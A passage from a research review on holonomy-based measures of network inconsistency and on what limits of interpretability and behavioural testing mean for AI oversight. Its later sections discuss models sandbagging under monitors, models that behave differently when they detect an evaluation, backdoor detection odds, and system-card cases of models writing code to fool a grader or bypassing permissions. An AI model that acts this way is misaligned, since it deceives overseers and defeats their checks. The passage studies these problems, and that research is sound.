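The choice of graph alone can produce a sizable harmonic part in the Hodge decomposition (the part that circulates around cycles without filled triangles). In Grant and Wang's graph of facts, random edge values should have an average of 66/360, or 18.3%, of their squared size in the harmonic part, and Grant and Wang measured 18.4% when they tested this. This share depends on the graph and would be the same for any model. It fell to about 0.9% when they joined all the paraphrases of each fact to one another and filled in the triangles.

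The graph also determines how long the cycles are. Longer cycles accumulate more estimation error, so a sparse graph may appear more inconsistent than a dense graph built from the same activations.

Grant and Wang used a second graph with one node for each sentence at each layer. Edges join the two paraphrases in a pair at each layer, and join each sentence to itself at the next layer, so each pair forms a square across every two neighbouring layers. They describe the square as a test of whether moving to the next layer and moving to the paraphrase give the same result in either order.

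We can check this by adding up the edge values around one square. Let $z_a$ and $z_b$ be the coordinates of the two paraphrases at the lower layer, let $z'_a$ and $z'_b$ be their coordinates at the upper layer, and let $R$ be the rotation that best carries all the sentences from the lower layer to the upper one. The value of an edge between paraphrases is the difference between their coordinates. The value of an edge between layers is the part of the change that $R$ doesn't explain, such as $z'_a - Rz_a$. (The method also subtracts each layer's average, which cancels here.) The total is

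$$(z_b - z_a) + (z'_b - Rz_b) - (z'_b - z'_a) - (z'_a - Rz_a) = (I - R)(z_b - z_a).$$

The upper layer's activations cancel out, so the total depends only on how the paraphrases differ at the lower layer and on the rotation between the two layers' coordinates. Grant and Wang note that only this can contribute to the harmonic part, and that they measure it in the coordinates given by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most.

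PCA determines each axis only up to its sign. If it reversed one axis between the two layers, the total would be nonzero even if the network had copied every activation unchanged. The total therefore depends on the choice of local coordinates, not only on the cycle. The actual holonomy of every square is the identity, because both paraphrases use the same $R$. Going up one side applies $R$, coming down the other undoes it, and the edges between paraphrases apply no rotation.

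### A measure that tracks fragility

Despite this problem, the measure from the sentence-and-layer graph is related to how models behave. Grant and Wang used 30 pairs of paraphrases to calculate the harmonic mass, which is the harmonic part's share of the squared size of all the edge values. Separately, they measured fragility by adding a random vector, 30% as long as the usual activations, to the activations at one layer and checking how often the output still contained the expected answer to a factual prompt.

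| Model | Harmonic mass, 2 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers | Answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 | 39.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 36.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.016 | 0.096 | 34.3% |
| Phi-2 | 0.033 | 0.109 | 0.067 | 27.5% |
| GPT-2 | 0.036 | 0.083 | – | 9.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.079 | 0.047 | 0.028 | 4.2% |

With two layers, the three models with the lowest harmonic mass were also the three most robust. The rank correlation between harmonic mass and fragility was 0.90 (p = 0.014). Harmonic mass still separated the three robust models from the three fragile ones when Grant and Wang used 64 or 128 coordinates instead of eight, for graphs of up to eight layers.

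The relationship is weaker with more layers. The rank correlation, calculated from the table, is about 0.77 for eight layers and 0.60 for 16 layers, where only five models have data. At 16 layers, Qwen, one of the robust models, has the highest harmonic mass. Six models is also a very small sample. If harmonic mass and fragility were unrelated, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance that the three most robust models had the three lowest values.

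GPT-2's score is low partly because the model normally recalls few facts. In a separate test without an added vector, it recalled 15% of such facts, while Llama-2-7B recalled 47%. Dividing each model's score by its normal performance would give a fairer measure of fragility.

The correlation may still be useful. Harmonic mass takes little compute, and if it predicted fragility in many more models, engineers could use it without knowing why it worked. But the correlation wouldn't be evidence that holonomy causes fragility, since the squares have no holonomy. A more direct explanation to test is that some models' main directions change more from one layer to the next.

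The image-classifier study also linked holonomy to robustness. Across four training methods, average holonomy had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy on images altered by an attack. Almost all of this correlation comes from one method, in which the classifier got 12% of ordinary images right and 68% of attacked ones, even though an attack is supposed to lower accuracy. Across the other three methods, the correlation is only about 0.27. Across all 20 individual classifiers, after controlling for accuracy on ordinary images, holonomy had no significant relationship with performance under attack (p = 0.36 and 0.25 for two attacks) or on corrupted images (p = 0.91).

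### Does closing a cycle help?

Grant and Wang also tested whether cycles improve performance on a practical task, matching a paraphrase to the right fact among others of the same type. For each of eight models, they found the 20 directions in which paraphrases differed least and compared sentences using only those directions. Accuracy averaged 80.8% when the graph joined paraphrases only in separate pairs, and 87.3% when a ring joined all the paraphrases of each fact.

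The ring's advantage could come from its cycle or from including more paraphrases of each fact. To separate these explanations, Grant and Wang compared a ring of five paraphrases with a path through six, which also has five edges but no cycle. The path beat the separate pairs by an average of 7.7 percentage points. The ring did only 0.5 points better than the path, and the difference was not significant for any model. The edge that closes the ring adds little because the other edges already determine its value. If a direction doesn't vary between any two neighbours along the path, it can't vary between the two ends.

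Using the cycles more directly worsened performance on GPT-2. When Grant and Wang projected its activations onto directions derived from the harmonic part, accuracy was 36.3%, compared with 49.1% for random directions. They also trained small additions to frozen models to judge how similar two sentences are. For GPT-2, including the transitions between layers and a penalty on holonomy reduced the correlation with human ratings from 0.668 to 0.658, a small but statistically significant loss. This did not help Mistral-7B either.

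The main text also states that the cycle measure didn't improve *steering*, which means changing a model's output by adding a vector to its activations. However, the supporting appendix describes only a retrieval test and lists steering with the cycles as something Grant and Wang had not tried. The negative result is therefore better supported for retrieval than for steering.

These results change how we should read the earlier workshop version of *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, which a reader could easily take as evidence that inconsistency around cycles strongly affects language models. It described splitting activations into a stable part, $H^0$, and a context-dependent part, $H^1$, "using sheaf cohomology", in which $H^1$ normally measures the failure of local data to fit together. Removing the $H^1$ dimensions from five models changed their output 3.5 to 26.5 times as much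 as removing control dimensions.

The graph behind that result joins each sentence only to its paraphrase, so it has no cycles. The later version states this and proves that the calculation reduces to an ordinary covariance matrix of the differences between paraphrases. It keeps the name "$H^1$ directions" only as a reminder that paraphrases differ strongly along these directions. The effects are still large, at 5.6 to 26.5 times the control in nine models, but they involve directions that vary with wording. The ratios are also partly due to an imperfect control, whose dimensions had only 13–53% of the total variability of the dimensions they were compared with.

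### Holonomy in feature planes

*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) tested whether holonomy in Gemma 2 2B is concentrated in the directions that an SAE identifies as meaningful. Richards chose two directions in the activation space after layer 12 and drew a small circle in the plane they span. At each point on the circle, he used derivatives to find how the next layer transforms that plane. He then carried a pair of axes around the circle from each transformed plane to the next, measured how far they had rotated, and divided the rotation by the circle's area.

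If the rotation comes from curvature, it should grow with the area of the loop, so doubling the radius should make it four times as large. Richards tested eight loops at three radii and found that the rotation grew almost exactly with the square of the radius, which rounding errors would not normally cause. The image-classifier study did not clearly pass this check, because its measured increase for small loops was statistically consistent with zero.

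Richards compared planes spanned by two features active on the text with planes spanned by one active and one inactive feature. Before looking at the results, he settled on the analysis and predicted that planes with two active features would have at least 25% more holonomy. Across 390 passages, they had about 26% less, with a 95% interval from 14% to 36% less.

This counts against the idea that holonomy marks where a model represents meaning, but it doesn't show that meaning reduces holonomy. Richards chose the active features for their strength, and a model may behave more smoothly along directions it is using strongly. Each control plane also contained one active feature, so the controls were not free of meaning. He had hoped to compare both types of plane with planes of random directions, but the length of the activation's projection onto the random planes was too different for a fair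 comparison.

Richards matched that length across planes by moving the centre of each loop away from the real activation, typically by 11 to 14 times the loop's radius, so the model might never produce the activations on the loop. The method also lets the axes stretch and shear as they travel, then extracts the rotation. Differences in total distortion explained about 40% of the variation in the gap between the two types of plane, so part of the measured gap may be a difference in distortion.

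### How the studies compare

The clearest case of a loop affecting a network is the earlier example of predictive-coding networks, where contradictory feedback could stall training. But the experimenter set that contradiction at the start of training, so the networks hadn't learned it. The experiment shows that an inconsistent loop can do harm, but not whether training tends to create such loops.

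The table applies the three questions to all the measurements.

| Network and cycles | Does training produce holonomy? | Do predictions depend on it? | Does it help the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheaf networks, triangles in graphs | Yes | They depend on the rotations, but perhaps not on holonomy | No benefit found |
| Llama, clusters of contexts | Present after training, but noise may explain part of it | Not among the study's main results | Not among the study's main results |
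| Four language models, rings of facts | None found beyond shuffled paraphrases | Not tested | No benefit for retrieval |
| Six language models, sentences and layers | The squares have no holonomy | A related measure correlates with fragility | Not tested |
| Image classifiers, loops of inputs | Measured values are close to rounding error | No clear link to robustness | Not tested |
| Gemma, loops in feature planes | Present after training | Not tested | Not tested |
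| Predictive coding, feedback loops | The experimenter put it there | Training depends on it | It can prevent learning |

Only the sheaf-network study addressed all three questions by experiment, and it had the advantage that its transports were already part of the network. For Llama and Gemma, even the first question is only partly answered. A network with random weights also bends its activations and would probably have some holonomy, so finding holonomy in a trained network doesn't show that training produced it.

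The table has no row for Chang and Chang's test of two routes through a transformer because their paper reports no results. They plan to include networks with random weights among their controls and to check whether high scores predict specific failures, such as a coding model changing its answer when someone renames a variable. Checking for such failures would be more useful than reporting another average holonomy, because a researcher could count how many the measure predicts and how many it misses.

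## What does the limit mean for oversight of AI systems?

Oversight means checking an AI system well enough to decide whether to train, deploy, restrict or stop it. If piecewise tools miss some properties of a whole network, we might argue that a clean inspection can't justify such a decision:

1. An overseer relies on tools that examine a system piece by piece.
2. Some property that matters for safety belongs to the system as a whole.
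3. The tools can't detect that property.
4. Therefore, a clean result from the tools doesn't show that the system is safe.

The conclusion follows if the premises are all true of the same tools and the same property, but no experiment described so far shows that they are. Other arguments, which don't involve cycles, support the same conclusion better.

### Testing the premises

Overseers rarely rely on edge-local tools alone. Linear probes aren't edge-local, behavioural tests run the whole network, and researchers who rank a circuit's edges by score usually then test the circuit by running it.

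The claim that some safety-relevant property depends on a cycle has the least support. None of the holonomy studies in the previous section tested for deception, goal-directedness or hidden coordination between AI systems, so a connection has been neither shown nor ruled out. The closest case is Mishra's agent, which passes every local check but reaches a conclusion that depends on its route. The agent is inconsistent rather than deceptive, and Mishra studied it only in theory and simulations.

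Roughly, a model is lying if it represents a claim as true but denies it, or represents it as false but asserts it. To detect this, an overseer needs to know both the representation and the statement, but doesn't have to carry anything around a loop. It is enough to read the representation with a probe and compare it with the model's output. The hard part is finding a probe that reliably detects whether the model represents a claim as true.

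An overseer may also need to combine evidence from many situations, or from the messages of several systems, to detect goals and coordination. This makes goals and coordination global in a broad sense, but doesn't make them properties of a cycle.

Whether a probe would miss a global property depends on whether the network computes it. A model that chooses its words to deceive someone presumably has to represent something about the deception, which a probe could detect.

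### Finding a problem and ruling one out

A tool can find evidence of a problem without covering the whole system. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. The overseer has a tool that raises an alarm for 60% of models with backdoors and 5% of models without them. An alarm would increase the probability of a backdoor to 57%, and no alarm would reduce it to about 4.5%.

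A clean result is therefore evidence of safety, but how strong it is depends on the 60% figure, which the overseer can measure only on models with known backdoors. If the tool is no more likely to raise an alarm for some new type of backdoor than for a sound model, a clean result does not change the probability that the model has that type.

An overseer can certify that a problem is absent only if they know the tool would have detected it wherever it occurred. Linear probes alone would not have been enough for the small text classifier described earlier, because it stored mentions of a country in a nonlinear form.

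### What an observer can distinguish

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) explains this asymmetry with a theory of what observers can tell apart. Every observer, whether a person, a model or a probe, sorts inputs into groups whose members look the same to it. These groups form the observer's *partition*. An observer that judges only from what it perceives must give the same verdict for every member of a group.

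In Mahran's example, each input is a solution to a problem. Its reasoning is either valid or flawed, and its final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, which gives 20 possible inputs. A judge who reads only the final answer sorts them into ten pairs. The judge sends a model each solution and accepts any reply with the same final answer.

A model that misreads every 8 as a 3 has to give the same reply to both, so it fails at least one of those tests. A model that reads both the answer and the reasoning can pass every test, but so can a model that reads only the answer. The judge can conclude that a model that passes distinguishes the ten answers, but not that it distinguishes nothing else. **Passing sets a floor on what the model can distinguish, but no ceiling.**

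With a second judge who reads the reasoning, passing would demonstrate a higher minimum ability, because a model that satisfied both judges would have shown that it can read the reasoning too. If the model failed, the judges couldn't tell from its replies whether it was unable to pass or was deliberately underperforming, which is known as sandbagging. Mahran proves that no behavioural test can distinguish a weak model from a stronger one that copies the weak model's behaviour exactly.

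Access to the model's activations helps, but a similar asymmetry applies. Let $\phi(s)$ be the activations for input $s$, and let $p$ be the probe's reading of them. Then

$$p(\phi(s_1)) \neq p(\phi(s_2)) \quad \text{implies} \quad \phi(s_1) \neq \phi(s_2).$$

If a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model distinguishes them. If the readings are equal, the model may still distinguish them, unless the probe gives different readings for any two different activations that the model can produce. A probe that reduces thousands of dimensions to one number will almost never do this. Even when a probe proves that a model makes a distinction, that doesn't prove the model has a problem. A model may distinguish honest text from dishonest text simply because it has to understand both.

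Internal access can also provide an independent source of evidence. Suppose a model controls one source, such as its written reasoning, and an overseer checks whether all the sources are consistent. Mahran proves that the model can then mislead the overseer only about differences that no other source detects, as long as the model's changes don't affect those other sources. A log that the model can't write to is an independent source, and a probe is independent to the extent that the model can't shape the activations the probe reads. A new monitor adds nothing if the existing ones can already distinguish everything it can.

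The theory also helps distinguish two ways local checks can fail. Separate readings of the three signs in a triangle together distinguish every case, so an overseer only has to combine them. The local checks in Mishra's ring return zero whether or not the ring is consistent, so combining their results can't show which is true.

Mahran's results assume that observers distinguish inputs perfectly or not at all, and that models carry no memory from one test to the next. To be sure of catching a model that confuses two inputs, the evaluator has to test both, which in practice would mean testing every input. The theorem about sandbagging proves that a perfect imitation exists, but not that a real model could compute it. Distinguishing inputs is also different from being good at a task. A language model that can repeat its prompt word for word counts as distinguishing every prompt, even if it understands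 none of them.

Concealment is often imperfect in practice. Mahran discusses an experiment by Li and colleagues in which models tried to underperform while a monitor read their reasoning and answers. Among the attempts that lowered the score, the monitor caught 94–98% when the models had no information about the monitor and 64–84% when they did.

An overseer can also alter the model, which the theorem doesn't cover. Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights. Models working at their true ability got worse as the noise increased, but models instructed to underperform got significantly better at some noise levels, in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. The noise probably disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the underlying ability.

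### What behavioural tests leave open

Similar reasoning applies to what a model will do after deployment. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that tests can't identify a model's alignment, meaning whether it follows the intended objectives or rules, under three assumptions:

- the evaluator observes only a finite set of interactions
- the possible models include some that respond to clues that a test is under way
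- two of the possible models behave identically in those interactions but differently elsewhere.

The last assumption is close to the conclusion itself, so the proof is short. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility. The theorem's importance depends on how often real models meet the assumptions.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the limit with agents that cross a grid containing lava and a bridge. The bridge has guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half the layouts after deployment. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes a risky shortcut when guardrails are scarce, because its objective is to minimise steps. A third needs the guardrails to find its way. All three can pass every test, so the tests can't distinguish the robust agent from the fragile one, or either of them from the agent with a different objective.

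More realistic tests reduce the problem. Let $I$ be the information that a model's observations give it about whether it is in a test or in deployment, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms). If tests and deployment are equally likely, the total variation distance $V$ between the model's behaviour in the two settings satisfies

$$V \le \sqrt{2I}.$$

$V$ is the largest possible difference in how often any type of action occurs between tests and deployment. Suppose the only clue to whether an interaction is a test appears in 45% of tests and 55% of real interactions. The clue gives about 0.005 nats of information, so no action can be more than about 10 percentage points more common in deployment. A model that misbehaved whenever the clue appeared would also misbehave in 45% of tests, which an evaluator would easily notice. If the clue never appeared in tests, the same model could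 pass them all. The bound is less useful for ruling out rare disasters, because an action that never occurs in tests could occur in one of every 1,000 real interactions and still be well within the bound.

Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B so that it complied perfectly when a prompt clearly signalled an evaluation and behaved differently when the signal was only implicit. This shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce such a model, but not that one would arise unintentionally. Santos-Grueiro mentions interpretability as a possible source of the missing evidence, but showing that an internal feature corresponds to robust alignment rather than to a habit that holds only during tests is still an open problem.

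### Why there is no perfect certificate

A still stronger demand is a procedure that can certify any AI system as aligned. The March 2026 version of Agarwal's *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (2026) argues that no such procedure can have all three of these properties:

- *soundness*: every system it certifies is aligned
- *generality*: it certifies every aligned system, and the certificate covers every possible input
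- *tractability*: it finishes in polynomial time, relative to the size of the system.

Achieving two of soundness, generality and tractability can be trivial. A procedure that rejects every system is sound and tractable, since it never certifies a misaligned one. Certifying every system is also tractable and never rejects an aligned one, but it isn't sound. More usefully, a slow search can be sound and general when the network and specification are both simple.

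The best argument against having all three properties is computational. Deciding whether a ReLU network's outputs satisfy a simple linear condition throughout a bounded region is already NP-complete. For idealised transformers with unlimited precision or unlimited written reasoning, no algorithm can decide every case. Real models have finite precision and a limited context, so a decision is possible in principle, but checking every input would take far too long. This difficulty, which doesn't come from cycles, alone rules out a procedure with all three properties (for ordinary ReLU networks, this assumes P ≠ NP).

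Agarwal's other two arguments are weaker. One relies on two conditions that no property can meet together under the paper's definitions. It assumes that swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, can change a network's alignment, but it also requires alignment to depend only on what the network computes. The swap doesn't change any output, so the network still computes the same thing. Agarwal supports the assumption with examples such as agents that pursue the wrong goal in new game levels, but those agents match well-behaved ones only in training, not on every input.

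A serious problem with sampling is that it can examine only finitely many inputs, so it can't rule out a failure on the others. The remaining argument is that every fast procedure has this problem, but a procedure with access to the weights can cover infinitely many inputs at once. Hadad and colleagues do this with certified circuits for small regions around chosen images.

Agarwal recommends giving up one property and stating which, such as generality (by certifying only a restricted set of inputs) or soundness (by using statistical testing). For example, if a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.1% of similar inputs. That would still allow up to about 1,000 failures in a million uses, and the estimate no longer applies if the model behaves differently outside tests.

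### Do internal readings help in practice?

We can't tell from these theorems how useful current tools are. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested whether tools that read activations help explain a model's behaviour. Their work came out of a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

They judged an explanation by the predictions it supports. For example, if misleading parameter names caused a model's coding error, renaming the parameters should usually prevent it. Their automated system, CHIVE, sampled 30 responses to each prompt and looked for unexpected behaviours. An AI agent then investigated each behaviour with 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred.

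They used the results to test other agents, mostly based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent saw a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also make five calls to one of three tools:

- an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words
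- an SAE.

All three tools had helped investigators in earlier tests on specially fine-tuned models. This time, none improved on reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models, three families of predictor models, and various attempts to get the agents to use the tools better.

The tools sometimes provided useful information. In the coding example, the natural-language autoencoder's output described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the misleading names. Other readings missed the relevant information or misled the agent, which cancelled out the gains. The readings usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but the transcript usually showed both already. The readings almost never indicated whether one caused the other.

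This failure resembles the earlier finding that a network may not use information a probe can decode. It doesn't support the argument about cycles, because none of these tools is edge-local and the questions weren't about loops.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that their test differs from Anthropic's practice. Anthropic often uses such tools for system cards, which report its evaluations of a model. Those investigations tend to involve more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, and this behaviour may have clearer internal representations. The investigations also often include claims about what a model believed, for example that it considered bypassing its permissions legitimate.

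Such claims still tend to imply a prediction. For example, learning that a model thought an action was legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have taken the action otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as "suggestive evidence". They also note that most case studies in system cards don't include a comparison with someone who reads only the transcript, so it is hard to tell how much the tools added. They don't say in their post how much weight internal readings should carry in a decision to release a model.

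Probes have done better at a different use, predicting a model's next action. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) built monitors for AI agents that can call external tools, for example to look up a share price or send an email. Their probes read a model's activations just before each step and predicted whether the step required a tool and how risky the tool call would be. They compared probes on the raw activations with probes on SAE features.

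| Test | Model | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the step need a tool? (held-out data) | Gemma 3 27B | 81.0% | 71.4% |
| Does the step need a tool? (held-out data) | GPT-OSS 20B | 81.8% | 75.3% |
| Does the step need a tool? (new benchmark) | Gemma 3 27B | 81.9% | 77.7% |
| Does the step need a tool? (new benchmark) | GPT-OSS 20B | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| How risky is the call? (new benchmark) | Gemma 3 27B | 52.9% | 43.7% |
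| How risky is the call? (new benchmark) | GPT-OSS 20B | 52.2% | 46.6% |

Raw activations gave better results than SAE features in five of the six comparisons. Tatsat and Shater still prefer SAE features because an auditor can see which ones contributed to a warning. For Gemma's risk probe, these included features for passwords and logging in, which make sense as signs of risk. For predicting whether GPT-OSS needed a tool, the leading features had labels such as "legal and formal language", which explain much less.

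A monitor can be useful before it is reliable enough to certify anything. The SAE probe flagged about three-quarters of the cases in which GPT-OSS failed to call a tool it needed. Such a flag could prompt a second check before the agent continues.

The risk probe for GPT-OSS shows why overall accuracy is a poor guide to safety. With SAE features, it classified 90.3% of held-out tool calls correctly, but labelling every call low-risk would have been 88.8% accurate. The probe correctly identified 49 of the 69 high-risk calls and rated 17 of the other 20 as low-risk. With raw activations and a slightly different set of calls, it identified 64 of 83 high-risk calls. The risk labels came from keywords in the tools' names and functions, so even a perfect score would not have meant that the probe detected every dangerous action.

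### How much should safety rely on interpretability?

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary, argues against trying to explain AI models from their neurons and circuits. It compares the models to the weather and the brain, where important properties emerge from huge numbers of weak interactions. It also argues that an explanation short enough for a person to understand would have to leave out unusual cases, where the risks often are. As evidence that the approach has had poor results, it cites Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025 to deprioritize SAEs, and a test in which SAEs detected harmful intent worse than a simple baseline did.

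Unusual cases are a good reason to doubt that anyone will produce a complete and readable explanation of a large model, but even a partial explanation can reveal such a case. For example, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from a small circuit that their models would close very long lists with the wrong number of brackets.

The argument from emergence is less specific, because the commentary doesn't identify a safety-relevant property that tools for studying neurons and circuits must miss. It recommends representation engineering instead, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to monitor or change a model's behaviour. Like linear probes, this method avoids the problems of studying neurons one at a time. Both are hard to use for certification, because failing to find a pattern for deception doesn't show that the model isn't deceptive.

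Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability", because alignment concerns what a model optimises for. The theorems about behavioural tests partly support this claim, but it would make interpretability necessary, not sufficient. Orgad and colleagues accept that much of the field has had little practical effect. They cite a benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled models better than interpretability methods did. They note that most methods require access to a model's weights, which outside researchers don't have for many of the most capable systems.

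Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has argued that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI but remains useful. In the backdoor example, a tool that misses 40% of backdoors can't certify that a model has none, but an alarm from it would still be a good reason to delay deployment. Several imperfect tools are more useful together if they miss different problems.

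Other researchers hope interpretability can eventually provide guarantees. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using renormalisation, a set of methods from physics for describing a system at a coarse scale while keeping track of how much the finer details matter. A researcher would choose a measurable behaviour $X$ and divide the network's features into those that matter for $X$ and those to ignore. The aim is to guarantee that changes to the ignored features alone cannot alter $X$ by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$.

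A guarantee like this would address the main weakness of piecewise tools, because it would bound the combined effect of everything left out, even if each part has only a small effect on its own. It would also bound how much any inconsistent cycle among the ignored features, even an undiscovered one, could affect $X$.

Greenspan and colleagues present this as a research agenda and acknowledge that current tools can't guarantee anything about what those tools miss. They expect the first such guarantees to apply to toy models under restricted conditions. It is unclear which methods from physics will work for neural networks, since a network has no obvious equivalent of physical distance to separate coarse structure from fine detail. An overseer would also have to choose $X$ in advance, so the guarantee wouldn't cover a danger that nobody had thought to measure.
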